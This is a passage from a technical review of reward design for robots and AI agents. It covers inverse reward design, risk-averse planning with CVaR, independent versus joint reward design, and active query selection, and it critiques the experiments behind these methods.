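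Classifier features were much harder for every method. The literal agent did worse because a single classifier mistake could mislead it. If the classifier labeled each lava square as a target one time in three, a map with five lava squares would have at least one false target 87 percent of the time. The robot using inverse reward design had difficulty because its model of the designer predicted behavior on a map that the classifier had already labeled, but its candidate rewards were linear in the 50 raw numbers. It had to find linear weights that reproduced behavior based on the labels while also working out how unsure to be about those weights. Finding weights that fit was much easier with raw observations because the proxy was already linear in the same numbers.

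The 2017 paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues shows these results in a bar chart and doesn't list the percentages in the text. The chart's scale goes up to 0.4 for the conditions with terrain indicators and 0.8 for the others. One reviewer asked what the error bars meant, but the published version doesn't explain them or give the number of runs.

The measure also limits the conclusions, because a robot that never moved would touch no lava and get a perfect score. The paper doesn't report how often the robots reached the target, how long they took, or how much true reward they earned. It also doesn't include a robot that used the same posterior but planned with the average reward, so the main experiment can't separate the benefit of the inference from the benefit of caution. The preliminary comparison of planning methods also used the side-effects and reward-hacking conditions, so the results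 in those two conditions may be somewhat too favorable.

No human designers took part in the experiments. In the two conditions with terrain indicators, the researchers chose the proxy weights uniformly at random, and in the other two they fixed the intended rewards themselves. Another reviewer described the environments as "simple toy MDPs" and wanted a real-world problem with a reward supplied by a person. The experiments show that the method can keep a robot away from an unfamiliar hazard when the assumptions about the designer are built in, but they provide little evidence about whether real designers fit those assumptions.

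### When caution costs too much

Lava was the only unfamiliar terrain in these experiments, and it was always bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would also avoid something unfamiliar and good, such as a giant pot of gold.

Suppose the third feature stands for a glittering square instead of lava, with a 99 percent chance of being worth 100 points and a 1 percent chance of being worth −10. Route C then has an expected reward of 96.9, compared with −8 for route D. If Rob's sample includes the −10 candidate, the worst score for C is −12, and he takes D. He gives up about 105 points on average to avoid a 1 percent chance of doing 4 points worse. With 100 draws, the sample would include that candidate about 63 percent of the time.

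One softer rule takes the average reward across the sampled candidates and subtracts a constant k times the variance. In the original lava example, the variance for route C is 24.9, so Rob takes the detour whenever k is above about 0.053. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) applied this rule to the reward of each state, and also tried the per-step worst case, on 12-by-12 grids in a system that also asked a person questions. Both rules made the planned routes less variable, but Liampas also observed a "blindness to success" that more sophisticated planners might reduce.

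Penalizing variance also penalizes good surprises. Suppose the unfamiliar square is equally likely to be worth 0 or 10 points. Route C is then worth either −2 or 8, both better than D. But its average is 3 and its variance is 25, so with k = 1 it scores −22 and Rob takes D, whereas the worst-case rule correctly chooses C.

### Conditional value at risk

How cautious a robot should be depends on what could go wrong. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, contrast a self-driving car that detects a strange object on the road with a robot vacuum that comes across an unfamiliar floor pattern. The car should slow down or change lanes, but the vacuum faces much less risk. Brown and colleagues consider it overly conservative for a robot to avoid every new patch of red flooring because it might be lava, and cite the 2017 paper as an example of this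 approach.

Their method, known as BROIL, uses conditional value at risk, or CVaR. Value at risk is the cutoff that separates the worst outcomes, say the worst 5 percent, from the rest. Conditional value at risk is the average of the outcomes beyond that cutoff. For a finite set of candidates, the formula is

CVaR_α[X] = max_σ (σ − E[(σ − X)₊] / (1 − α))

where X is the score of a policy under a randomly drawn reward, α is 0.95 for the worst 5 percent, and the plus sign means that negative values count as zero. If a candidate straddles the cutoff, the formula counts only the part of its probability that falls within the worst 5 percent.

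In the example with the glittering square, the worst 5 percent of outcomes for route C consists of a 1 percent chance of scoring −12 and a 4 percent chance of scoring 98. The average is 76, so Rob takes C. If the square could subtract 10,000 points instead of 10, the average would be about −1,922, and he would take the detour. Value at risk would be 98 in both cases because it depends only on the score at the cutoff, not on how bad the outcomes beyond it are.

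BROIL combines this measure with the ordinary average:

λ E[X] + (1 − λ) CVaR_α[X]

With λ = 1, the method maximizes ordinary expected reward, and with λ = 0 it gives the most cautious policy for the chosen α. In the lava example with α = 0.95, C has an average of −6.68 and a CVaR of −12, so Rob crosses the lava only if λ is above about 0.75. The method can find the best policy by linear programming. Brown and colleagues report that, once it has the posterior, it can solve problems with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop.

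One experiment involved machines whose risk of expensive damage rises with age. The agent could replace parts or do nothing, and it planned with 2,000 reward functions sampled from a prior. With λ = 1, it never replaced anything, because doing nothing was cheaper on average. With λ = 0, it sometimes replaced parts in the two middle-aged states and always did so in the oldest. Intermediate values greatly reduced the worst losses while lowering expected reward only slightly.

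The reference-point problem also affected CVaR in a second experiment. An agent saw one demonstration on a grid of red and white squares, in which the person stayed on white. This left it unclear how bad red was, or whether a shortcut through red would be worthwhile from other parts of the grid. When the agent planned for the worst 5 percent of total scores, it took a shortcut through a red square. Some candidate reward functions also penalized white squares heavily, so a long route over white looked risky too. When the agent measured its score relative to the demonstrator's, it avoided red completely. The demonstrator had also crossed white squares, so their penalties mattered less in the comparison, and red became the main risk.

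The demonstrator serves as the baseline here, as the training feature counts do in inverse reward design. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) explains that an agent with this baseline can still outperform the demonstrator where it is confident about which states are good or bad, while staying close to the demonstrated behavior where it is unsure.

Brown and colleagues note that their planner would work with a posterior from inverse reward design, but they didn't test it with one. A softer risk measure still requires someone to choose α, λ and a baseline. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected the solution to depend mainly on asking the designer follow-up questions, since the robot could learn from an answer whether it was looking at lava or gold.

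### A recent test of cautious planning

Planning often takes less computation than inferring the posterior, which has traditionally required solving a planning problem repeatedly for different rewards. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) avoid much of this work with a method called QVIRL. It learns from demonstrations rather than a written proxy, but it also produces a probability distribution over rewards.

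QVIRL starts with Q-values. The Q-value of an action is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and then behaves optimally, with later rewards counting for less. Working out Q-values from a reward function requires planning, but going the other way takes only one step:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[max Q(s′, a′)]

The reward for an action is its Q-value minus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. A neural network estimates a mean and a standard deviation for each Q-value, and the method uses these estimates to derive the uncertainty about rewards.

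One illustration closely resembles Rob's choice. On a small grid, the agent knows the reward of every square almost exactly, except for one on the shortest path from a corner to the goal. Its prior for that square's reward has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 10. It sees one demonstration, which would make sense whether or not crossing the square was a good idea. When the agent plans with the average reward, crossing has a Q-value of 8.0 and going around has one of 5.2, so it crosses. When it plans with the mean minus two standard deviations, the Q-value of crossing falls to 2.7, so it goes around.

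Bajgar and colleagues also compared average and CVaR planning on 100 random 8-by-8 grids, with five short demonstrations for each grid. They computed the posterior in three ways: with QVIRL, with a slower and more accurate sampling method called ValueWalk, and with an older approximation called AVRIL. In the table, 0 is the score of a random policy and 100 is the score of the best policy, both under the true reward. The last two columns show how each policy scores under the rewards in ValueWalk's posterior, and "worst tenth" is the CVaR for the worst 10 percent of those rewards.

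| Posterior used for planning | Planning rule | True reward | Average over posterior | Worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | Average | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| ValueWalk | CVaR | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL | Average | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL | CVaR | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL | Average | −22.2 | 5.4 | −86.3 |
| AVRIL | CVaR | 36.7 | 27.1 | 14.0 |

With ValueWalk, caution lowered the average score over the posterior by 4.4 points and raised the score in the worst tenth by 2.2, with almost no change in true reward. With QVIRL, it lowered the average by 16.8 points and raised the worst tenth by only 0.7, well within the margin of error. Bajgar and colleagues suggest that QVIRL captures the extremes of the posterior less accurately than the mean. A risk-averse planner depends on those extremes, so caution can reduce the average score without giving much protection. With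 AVRIL, whose posterior was far too confident and often wrong, planning for the worst tenth improved all three scores.

The policy that was best under the true reward scored 100 on that measure but −4.1 in the worst tenth. The demonstrations covered at most 25 of the 64 squares, and this policy did not avoid the others, so it looks reckless to a robot that has only those demonstrations.

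## Is it easier to write one reward per environment?

A robot can be less cautious when it has more evidence about the true reward, and Alice can supply more evidence by designing for several training environments instead of one. If she writes a single reward for all of them, she can need many rounds of trial and error, because a change that corrects the robot's behavior in one environment may spoil it in another.

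Even in a tiny world, experts have trouble writing one reward that suits every layout. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 30 people with a background in reinforcement learning to write such a reward for a version of the food-and-water grid that Singh, Lewis and Barto had used. With food and water in adjacent corners, 83 percent of the rewards led to the best behavior, but with food and water in opposite corners, only 47 percent did. One participant gave the agent half a point for each step on which it was hungry but not thirsty, and a full point when it was neither. That worked when the food was close to the water, but when the food was far away, the agent earned the most reward by staying hungry.

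In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), Ellis Ratner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Anca Dragan suggest that the designer write a separate proxy reward for each training environment. Each proxy has to work only in its own environment. The robot then infers a single true reward from all the proxies. Ratner and colleagues call this independent reward design, as opposed to the usual joint reward design, in which the designer writes one reward for all the environments.

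### Combining the proxies

The method applies the designer model from the 2017 paper once for each environment and multiplies the results:

P(w | w̃₁, …, w̃_N) ∝ P(w) × P(w̃₁ | w, M̃₁) × … × P(w̃_N | w, M̃_N)

Multiplying is correct only if the proxies are independent given the true reward, so that a mistake on one map doesn't make the same mistake more likely on the next.

Suppose Alice writes a separate reward for each of two maps. Her original map has routes A (four steps on dirt) and B (two on grass), and the earlier test map has routes C (two steps on dirt and one on lava) and D (eight on dirt). For the original map she writes (−1, −3, 0), as before. The test map has no grass, so she writes (−1, 0, −10), which sends Rob along D. Her only alternative there was (−1, 0, 0), which would have sent him across the lava. The calculation below uses β = 1 and four equally likely candidates.

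| True weights (dirt, grass, lava) | Probability of her proxy on map 1 | Probability of her proxy on map 2 | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −3, 0) | 0.881 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| (−1, −3, −10) | 0.881 | 0.982 | 0.879 |
| (−1, −1, 0) | 0.119 | 0.002 | under 0.001 |
| (−1, −1, −10) | 0.119 | 0.982 | 0.119 |

Neither proxy works on both maps. The one for the first map would send Rob across the lava on the second, and the one for the second would send him over the grass on the first. Averaging the two proxies is worse, because the result, (−1, −1.5, −5), sends Rob over the grass on one map and across the lava on the other. Alice gave a terrain zero only because it was missing from the map, but a plain average treats that zero as her opinion of the terrain. The average of the posterior is about (−1, −2.76, −9.97), which gives the right route on both maps.

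Ratner and colleagues plan with this posterior average, which is simpler than risk-averse planning. They want to make rewards easier to write, not to make the robot more cautious.

Each environment also needs its own normalizing constant. Ratner and colleagues estimate it from K randomly drawn proxies, a technique called Monte Carlo integration:

Ẑ(w) = (1/K) Σₖ exp(β R(ξₖ; w))

Every sampled weight lies between 0 and 1, and ξₖ is the best trajectory under the k-th proxy. With five environments and 1,000 sampled proxies, there are 5,000 planning problems to solve. Unlike the 2017 approximation, the formula has no term for the best behavior under w. The Metropolis algorithm then draws candidate rewards from the posterior, and the robot averages them.

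### Separating two ideas

Independent reward design changes two things at once. The designer writes a reward for one environment at a time, and the robot treats those rewards as evidence of what the designer intended. If the robot did better than an agent that literally optimized one joint reward for all the environments, the improvement might come entirely from the inference and not from writing separate rewards.

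Ratner and colleagues therefore used two baselines. In nominal joint design, the robot maximizes the joint reward as written. In augmented joint design, the robot runs the inference on the same joint reward, as though the designer had written it separately for each environment, and plans with the posterior mean. The nominal baseline represents ordinary practice, so it is the comparison an engineer would want. Comparing against the augmented baseline shows whether separate rewards still have an advantage when both methods use the inference.

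Apart from its normalizing constant, the augmented formula depends only on the behavior that the joint reward produces in each environment. If Alice had written (−1, −3, −10) for both maps, Rob would have taken routes A and D, as he did with her separate proxies, and his evidence would have been the same. So if independent design beats the augmented baseline, it is probably because people came closer to the right behavior when they worked on one environment at a time.

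### The grid-world study

For the first user study, the researchers recruited 30 participants in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants used sliders to set the reward weights for a robot crossing a grid with several kinds of terrain. Each person designed rewards for the same five environments twice, once with the environments shown separately and once with them shown all together. Each environment had a different mix of terrains, and none contained every kind.

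The researchers measured how long each process took and how much regret the resulting reward produced on 100 randomly generated test environments. Regret is the true reward lost compared with the best possible behavior. Participants also rated statements about speed and ease, such as one about going back and forth a lot between slider values.

Independent design took less time and led to lower regret than nominal joint design. The evidence on time was fairly weak (p = 0.04, so a difference at least this large would occur about 4 percent of the time if the process had no effect). Passing the joint reward through the inference reduced its regret, but independent design still had significantly lower regret. The mean ease rating was 2.35 for joint design and 5.49 for independent design.

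Every participant did the independent process first. Ratner and colleagues reasoned that practice would help people with the joint process, so this order may have put their own method, independent design, at a slight disadvantage. But participants may also have been tired or bored by the second round, which would have hurt joint design. Because the order was fixed, we can't tell how far the two effects cancel out.

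### The robot arm study

A second study, with 60 participants from the same marketplace, varied the order because a pilot had shown strong learning effects. Participants planned movements for a simulated seven-joint Jaco arm in a room with a table, a vase and a person. The four features were based on the distance from the arm's hand to the person's head, the person's torso, the vase and the table. After changing the weights, participants could run the simulation to see how the arm would move.

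The results were similar. Independent design was faster and led to lower regret than both forms of joint design, and participants found it easier than either. Because the order varied, these results are better evidence than the grid study's that the design process itself made the difference.

Across the two studies, independent design took 51.4 percent less time on average, raised the ease rating by 84.6 percent and reduced regret by 69.8 percent. The ease rating rose by 134 percent in the grid study, so it must have risen by well under 84.6 percent in the arm study, which had the better experimental design.

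### What the participants did not have to do

In both studies, participants could see the trajectory they were supposed to produce. The researchers had generated it from a hidden reward, which let them calculate regret and kept people from interpreting the task differently. But this meant participants didn't have to decide what the robot should do in each environment, which is part of a designer's job. The hidden reward also guaranteed that at least one setting of the sliders would work in every environment. A real designer may be missing a feature that the task requires, in which case tuning can't produce a good joint reward.

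People can still write the wrong reward when they can see the behavior they want. Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, showed 15 people videos of robots and asked them to fill in a table of scores that would produce the same behavior. In the main study, 53 percent of the rewards were wrong, and another 9 percent allowed the intended behavior but also allowed something else. In two follow-up versions, a third were wrong.

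Mechanical Turk workers may also approach the task differently from engineers. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, studied 11 reinforcement learning practitioners who tuned eight weights for a simulated lunar lander. About half received a score for how well their reward agreed with an expert's preferences. Those without the score changed the weights 50 times on average, and agents trained on their final rewards landed on the pad only 20 percent of the time. Each person worked with or without the score, never both, which avoids the ordering problem in the grid study but left groups of just five and six people. The study tested feedback rather than separate environments, so it is evidence about how hard the tuning is for professionals, but not about whether dividing it up would help them.

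People also do less of this tuning by hand than they did in 2018. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) reports that rewards written and revised by language models typically far surpass human-written ones, although later revisions mostly adjust coefficients. Someone still has to check the behavior, though. Nine learned policies earned at least 75 percent of the benchmark reward on a set of humanoid robot tasks, but two of the researchers watched them and rated all nine as unnatural. Each revision to a joint reward means rechecking the behavior in every environment, while a revision to a separate reward means rechecking only one.

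### Feasible reward sets

Ratner and colleagues ran three further studies with the grid-world procedure, each with 80 new participants, to find out when independent design helps. On average, it reduced time by 25.7 percent and regret by 43.6 percent, which were smaller reductions than in the two main studies.

One of these studies looked at the feasible reward set, which contains every reward that produces the desired trajectory ξ in an environment M, to within a tolerance ε:

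F_ε(M, ξ) = { w : d(ξ, ξ_w) ≤ ε }

where ξ_w is the best trajectory under w and d measures how far apart two trajectories are. On the grids, ε was 0, so the trajectories had to match exactly. An independent designer has to find one member of each environment's set, which can be a different reward each time. A joint designer has to find a reward in the intersection, meaning one that belongs to all the sets.

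Suppose there are five maps, half of all possible rewards work on each, and a reward's success on one map is independent of its success on the others. Someone guessing at random would need about two tries per map, or ten in total, to find five separate rewards. Only 1 in 32 rewards would work on all five maps, so finding a joint reward would take about 32 tries. If 80 percent of rewards worked on each map, however, it would take about six tries to find separate rewards and only three to find a joint one. People don't guess at random, but the arithmetic shows why joint design should suffer most when few rewards work on every map.

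Ratner and colleagues compared four groups of five environments, in which the feasible sets were large or small on average and their intersection was also large or small. In independent design, participants spent less time on environments with larger feasible sets. In joint design, a larger intersection also seemed to save time, but the evidence was weak (p = 0.11). Across the four groups, independent design was faster and produced lower regret. Its advantage in regret was clear when the feasible sets were large, but smaller and not statistically significant when they were small. Each combination had only one group of environments, so some of these differences may come from the particular maps.

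Small feasible sets were harder for designers, yet they led to lower regret on the test environments. On Alice's first map, any grass penalty above 2 sends Rob along the dirt, which is 80 percent of the range if she considers penalties from 0 to 10. If the map also had a spot where Rob should cross one step of grass rather than take four of dirt, the penalty would have to be between 2 and 4, only 20 percent of the range. Alice would need more attempts to find a value that works, but Rob would learn much more from it about how she feels about grass. The highest regret in the study came from environments where the sets and their intersection were both large, since many wrong rewards also produced the right behavior there.

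Research on inverse reinforcement learning uses the same concept. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes methods that estimate the whole feasible set instead of picking one of the many rewards that fit the behavior. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) extends the concept to several imperfect demonstrations and proves that adding more never enlarges the set. By contrast, the posterior in independent reward design only lowers the probability of a reward that fails on one map, so a single bad proxy from Alice doesn't rule out the true reward.

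New evidence narrows the set of possible rewards only if it differs from the old evidence. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier proofs that rewards can transfer to new environments when the demonstrations come from environments with sufficiently different dynamics (the rules for how actions change the world).

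### Features per environment

Another study varied how many of the five terrains appeared in each environment. Independent design did better with three or four terrains, and the processes performed about the same with two or all five.

Ratner and colleagues had predicted this pattern. With two terrains, there is only one trade-off to get right, and it is easy under either process. When all five are present, an independent designer has to set every weight for every map and gains little from designing for each map separately. The effect was clearest in the ease ratings, where the advantage with three or four terrains remained after a strict correction for 28 comparisons. The differences in time and regret did not remain after that correction, though they did appear in the comparisons the researchers had planned in advance.

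The main grid study used maps with some terrains missing, which favors independent design. The arm study fits this pattern less well, because independent design still did better even though every room contained the table, the vase and the person. One possible explanation is that an object far from the arm's path hardly affects the choice of weights, so a designer can mostly ignore it.

### Number of environments

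The last study used sets of three, five, seven and nine environments. Independent design had lower regret and higher ease ratings overall, but it was significantly faster only with five environments, the number used in the main grid study. Three environments are few enough that a joint reward is manageable. With seven or nine, the independent designer has more separate rewards to write.

If people searched at random, the gap in time would keep widening as environments were added, because the intersection would keep shrinking. The study found no sign of that, perhaps because a person who has solved a few maps jointly starts the next one with weights that are nearly right. But the study had only 20 people for each number of environments, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference. Ratner and colleagues write in the conference version's abstract that independent design "compares favorably"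 with joint design, while the preprint uses "outperforms."

Nine environments are still very few for a system such as a self-driving car, whose developers may have millions of recorded miles to choose from. They could not write a separate reward for every traffic scene, and Ratner and colleagues left open how to pick a useful subset. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) kept both the joint and the independent process but had the robot choose the next environment.

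## What should the robot ask the designer?

So far the designer has decided what evidence the robot receives. The robot may learn faster if it can ask for the evidence it lacks. In Mindermann and colleagues' method, the robot offers the designer a few reward functions and asks which works best in a single training environment. In the method of He and Dragan, the robot proposes a new environment and asks the designer for a reward that works there.

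### A choice between two bad flights

Mindermann and colleagues illustrate their method, active inverse reward design, with a flight-shopping assistant. Alice wants a cheap flight, but she would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid a red-eye (a flight with an overnight leg). The best flight available is a nonstop for $7. Her first reward puts a weight of −1 on price, and the assistant picks a $6 flight with a layover. After she adds a weight of −5 on stops, it picks the $7 flight, and she thinks she has finished. But she has forgotten about red-eyes, and the assistant later buys one because it is cheaper.

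The following three flights fit this story. The last two columns show each flight's price plus what Alice would pay to avoid its drawbacks.

| Flight | Total cost if she doesn't mind red-eyes | Total cost if she would pay $3 to avoid one |
|---|---|---|
| $6, one stop, overnight | 11 | 14 |
| $7, nonstop, overnight | 7 | 10 |
| $8, one stop, daytime | 13 | 13 |

The $7 flight is the best in both columns and stays the best as long as avoiding a red-eye is worth less than $6 to her. Her finished reward therefore reveals very little about red-eyes. The order of the other two flights is more informative. The $6 flight ranks above the $8 flight if she would pay less than $2 to avoid a red-eye, and below it if she would pay more.

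To get that comparison from Alice, the assistant offers her two reward functions that both ignore stops. One penalizes only price and leads to the $6 flight. The other also penalizes red-eyes and leads to the $8 flight. Alice wants neither flight, so she has to say which is less bad. When she picks the reward that leads to the $8 flight, the assistant learns that she would probably pay more than $2 to avoid a red-eye.

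In the designer model from the 2017 paper, how much the assistant learns depends heavily on which rewards it asks Alice to choose from. Suppose β is 1, and the assistant thinks Alice is equally likely to put the cost of a red-eye at $0 or $3. If she can choose among three rewards, one for each flight, she picks the one that leads to the $7 flight 98 percent of the time if her cost is $0 and 94 percent of the time if it is $3. Seeing that choice lowers the assistant's probability that her cost is $3 from 50 to 49 percent. If she has only the two rewards above and picks the one that leads to the $8 flight, that probability rises from 50 to 86 percent.

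Even a designer who never made mistakes would reveal more by comparing proxies two at a time than by picking the best of all of them. If ten proxies lead to ten different behaviors, asking for the best one has only ten possible answers, and asking again adds nothing. Pairwise comparisons can uncover the whole ranking, which is one of 3,628,800 possible orders.

### Expected information gain

In both methods, the robot compares possible questions by their expected information gain, which is how much it expects an answer to reduce its uncertainty about the true reward. Uncertainty here means entropy, −Σ p log p, where the sum runs over the possible outcomes and p is the probability of each. With base-2 logarithms, entropy is measured in bits, and an even chance between two outcomes has an entropy of 1 bit.

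Mindermann and colleagues calculate the gain from the designer's possible answers:

Gain = H[answer] − E( H[answer | true reward] )

The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what Alice will answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew her true reward, averaged over the posterior. The second term is needed because her answers are noisy. If two reward functions lead to the same flight, Alice can only pick one at random. Both terms are then 1 bit, so the gain is zero, even though the first term alone would make the question look useful.

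The gain is 0.98 − 0.68 = 0.30 bits for the choice between the two bad flights, and 0.293 − 0.275, or about 0.02 bits, for the choice among all three rewards. The robot learns little from the second question because Alice's answer is easy to predict whatever she thinks of red-eyes.

### Discrete queries and feature queries

In a discrete query, the robot offers a short list of complete reward functions. Finding the best list by brute force is impractical, because a pool of 100 reward functions contains about 75 million sets of five. Mindermann and colleagues instead build the list greedily. The robot starts with a randomly chosen reward function, then repeatedly adds the one that most increases the expected information gain until the list is long enough. This takes a few hundred evaluations.

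The robot does all the planning for the pool before the questions start, so Alice doesn't have to wait while it plans. A small random pool still covers most of the possible behaviors, because many reward functions lead to the same behavior. The pool limits only which questions the robot can ask, and the robot can still consider any number of candidate true rewards.

Short lists have a practical advantage too. With a list of five, the normalizing constant in the designer model has only five terms.

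Two complete reward functions may differ in many weights, and Alice may prefer the first on some weights and the second on others. Feature queries are meant to be easier to answer. The robot fixes most of the weights and asks Alice to set one, two or three others, perhaps by moving sliders and watching how the behavior changes.

The fixed weights determine what Alice's answer reveals. Suppose the assistant fixes the weight on price at −1 and asks her to set the penalty for red-eyes. If the weight on stops is fixed at −5, every penalty below 6 leads to the $7 flight, so her setting reveals little. If it is fixed at 0, a penalty below 2 leads to the $6 flight and a penalty above 2 leads to the $8 flight, so her setting shows which of those two she prefers. The robot therefore has to choose the fixed weights as well as the free ones. Mindermann and colleagues do this with a random search followed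 by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps toward a higher information gain. Even at the settings that required the most computation, this took a few seconds per question on one graphics processor.

### Tests with simulated designers

Mindermann and colleagues tested the method in two domains, each with 20 features. In flight shopping, the robot chose one of 100 flights whose features were random numbers. In "Chilly World," it moved around a 10-by-10 grid with random walls and 20 objects, and was supposed to approach the hot objects and avoid the cold ones.

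The robot asked 20 questions about one training environment. After each answer, it planned in 100 new environments using the average reward under its posterior, and the researchers measured its regret. The designer was a program that sampled answers from the designer model with β = 0.5, and the robot's inference used the same model and β.

The first experiment compared randomly chosen lists of different lengths. The longest list contained all 10,000 candidate rewards, which amounts to full inverse reward design, and the simulated designer chose from it 20 times. Longer lists did better on the first question because the answer immediately pointed to good behavior in the training environment. But after about five questions, short lists did better than full inverse reward design, where the answers kept pointing to the best behavior and gave little information about the rest. Mindermann and colleagues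 suggest that a robot might do well to start with a long list and then switch to short ones.

Greedily choosing questions by information gain also helped. With five reward functions per list, it led to much lower regret than random lists and matched a search through 10,000 random lists, which took far longer. The gap between greedy and random selection widened over time, probably because a random question is unlikely to reduce the little uncertainty that remains late in the process. For feature queries with one free weight, optimizing both the free feature and the fixed weights worked best, but choosing only the free feature worked nearly as well and took less computation.

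In another experiment, the true reward was quadratic, with hundreds of terms for combinations of features. A traveler with such a reward might mind a layover much more at night than during the day. The robot could only ask about linear rewards, but it still inferred the quadratic one. This works because a linear reward only has to select a flight for Alice to judge, and her judgment can reflect any preference she has.

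The robot did badly when it wrongly assumed that the true reward was linear too. Its posterior had low entropy, so it appeared to have nearly finished learning, but its regret in new environments was high. None of its candidate rewards was right, so more answers from the designer only made it more confident in the wrong ones that fit best. A robot that stopped asking once its posterior had low entropy would stop too soon, and risk-averse planning would offer little protection because the candidates left in the posterior would mostly agree.

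*Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Park and Collins, 2026) reports a similar result from simulations of an assistive robot learning what its user values from a series of comparisons. The simulated users had nonlinear rewards. A flexible reward model kept improving as comparisons accumulated, while a linear model's error in predicting preferences never fell to 10 percent.

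The simulated designers in the 2018 experiments answered every question equally well. Mindermann and colleagues found that longer lists reduced total regret when the true reward was nonlinear, but they call it unrealistic to assume that people answer long lists as accurately as short ones. They left testing this with real designers for later work.

### Why not just show trajectories?

Mindermann and colleagues designed every question so that Alice could answer it by looking at the flights that the reward functions lead to. They considered the objection that the robot could then simply show her flights, but they still see several advantages in asking about rewards. There are usually far fewer sensible rewards than possible trajectories, so good questions are easier to find. One slider covers many reward functions at once, and three can cover hundreds. A designer who understands the features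 may be able to set a weight without looking at any behavior. A trajectory that is the best one under some reward is also easier to make sense of than a random one.

People probably can't judge reward functions well by comparing them directly. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to choose between pairs of reward functions for the food-and-water grid. The participants had videos of 12 trajectories and an expert's ranking of them. Using these and the two formulas, they picked the reward function that trained better agents 65 percent of the time, and 55 percent of the participants did no better than chance. When they also saw a score for how well each formula agreed with the expert's ranking, they were right 93 percent of the time.

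These participants couldn't see how an agent would behave under either reward, which Mindermann and colleagues would let Alice do. The study doesn't count against their method as a whole, but it does weaken the idea that designers can do without seeing trajectories. Sliders may also be hard to use. In Muslimani and colleagues' lunar lander study, described earlier, participants who saw an agreement score still changed their eight weights 44 times on average, and agents trained on their final rewards landed on the pad 63 percent of the time. A feature query with one slider requires much less of the designer, but nobody in these studies tried one.

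### Choosing the next environment

Engineers tune rewards for self-driving cars by trial and error, and they may discover a traffic scene where the reward fails only after the car is on the road. In He and Dragan's method, assisted reward design, the robot looks for such scenes during development.

They model the process as a Markov decision process in which each step is a round of design. The state is the set of environments the designer has worked on so far and the true reward, which the robot can't see. The robot acts by adding an environment to the set. The designer responds with a new proxy reward, and the robot updates its posterior. The aim is to pick a series of environments that leads to good behavior after deployment.

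The robot can't optimize that aim directly because it doesn't know which environments it will meet. He and Dragan therefore have it choose the environment with the highest expected information gain about the true reward, because a robot that knew the true reward would have no regret in any environment. The robot looks only one round ahead and, to keep the calculation manageable, assumes that a designer with a given true reward would write exactly that reward.

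Rob's terrain maps show why this tends to reveal failures. After Alice's first proxy, (−1, −3, 0), he was undecided between two candidates that differ only on lava. Suppose he can ask her for another reward on the same map, or for one on the map where he can cross lava or take a long detour on dirt. By the formula for discrete queries, with one proxy for each route, he would gain about 0.12 bits from the first question and 0.92 from the second. So he asks the second, about the map where following her first proxy would be a mistake if she minds lava. An environment is informative when the remaining candidates favor different behavior there, and the current proxy can agree with only some of them, so it may fail there.

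### The cost of a question

The robot represents its posterior with a particle filter, a list of 500 candidate rewards called particles. When a new proxy arrives, the robot uses the designer model to calculate, for each particle, how likely the designer would be to choose that proxy if the particle were the true reward. It then draws a new list of 500 from the old one, favoring particles that made the proxy more likely, so good candidates can appear several times and poor ones tend to drop off.

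Before each question, the robot considers 64 environments and plans a trajectory for every particle in each, or 32,000 planning problems in all. Planning them one at a time, the researchers could produce 2.57 trajectories a second, so this would have taken about three and a half hours. Planning in batches of 500 raised the rate to 158 a second, and a proposal took about four minutes. Batching relied on smooth formulas for the car's motion and its reward, so the speed-up wouldn't carry over to every robot.

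He and Dragan also reduced the planning needed to compute the normalizing constant. The 2017 paper included an extra term for the best behavior under each candidate reward. They replaced that behavior with the behavior under the designer's proxy, which the robot has already worked out, but this loses some of the benefit of the original term.

### The merging car

In the test problem, a simulated car had to merge into the left lane of a three-lane highway with two other vehicles and two traffic cones. The car's reward had six features: speed, control effort, position in the lane, and closeness to other vehicles, to obstacles and to the edges of the road. By varying the starting positions, He and Dragan created about 274,000 environments for development and 91,000 for deployment. The other vehicles tended to start closer to the car in the deployment set.

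Information gain was compared with two simpler ways of choosing the next environment. One picked at random, and the other picked the most difficult one, where difficulty was the sum of 1/distance over all the vehicles and cones.

In tests with simulated designers, the robot proposed nine environments one at a time, from each of six starting environments. Information gain led to lower regret at deployment than either alternative, whether the designer wrote one reward for all the environments or a separate one for each (p < 0.05). It also outperformed a literal agent that followed the latest proxy. The robot's inference assumed a β of 1, but the simulated designers were much less reliable, with a β of at most 0.1. These results therefore don't depend on the robot having the right β, though the 2018 results might.

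The environments it proposed were also the ones where the current rewards did worst compared with their average at deployment. Some looked easy. In one, the car crashed on a road with only two other vehicles. The difficulty rule kept proposing similar crowded scenes, which caused few failures, probably because earlier revisions had already dealt with them.

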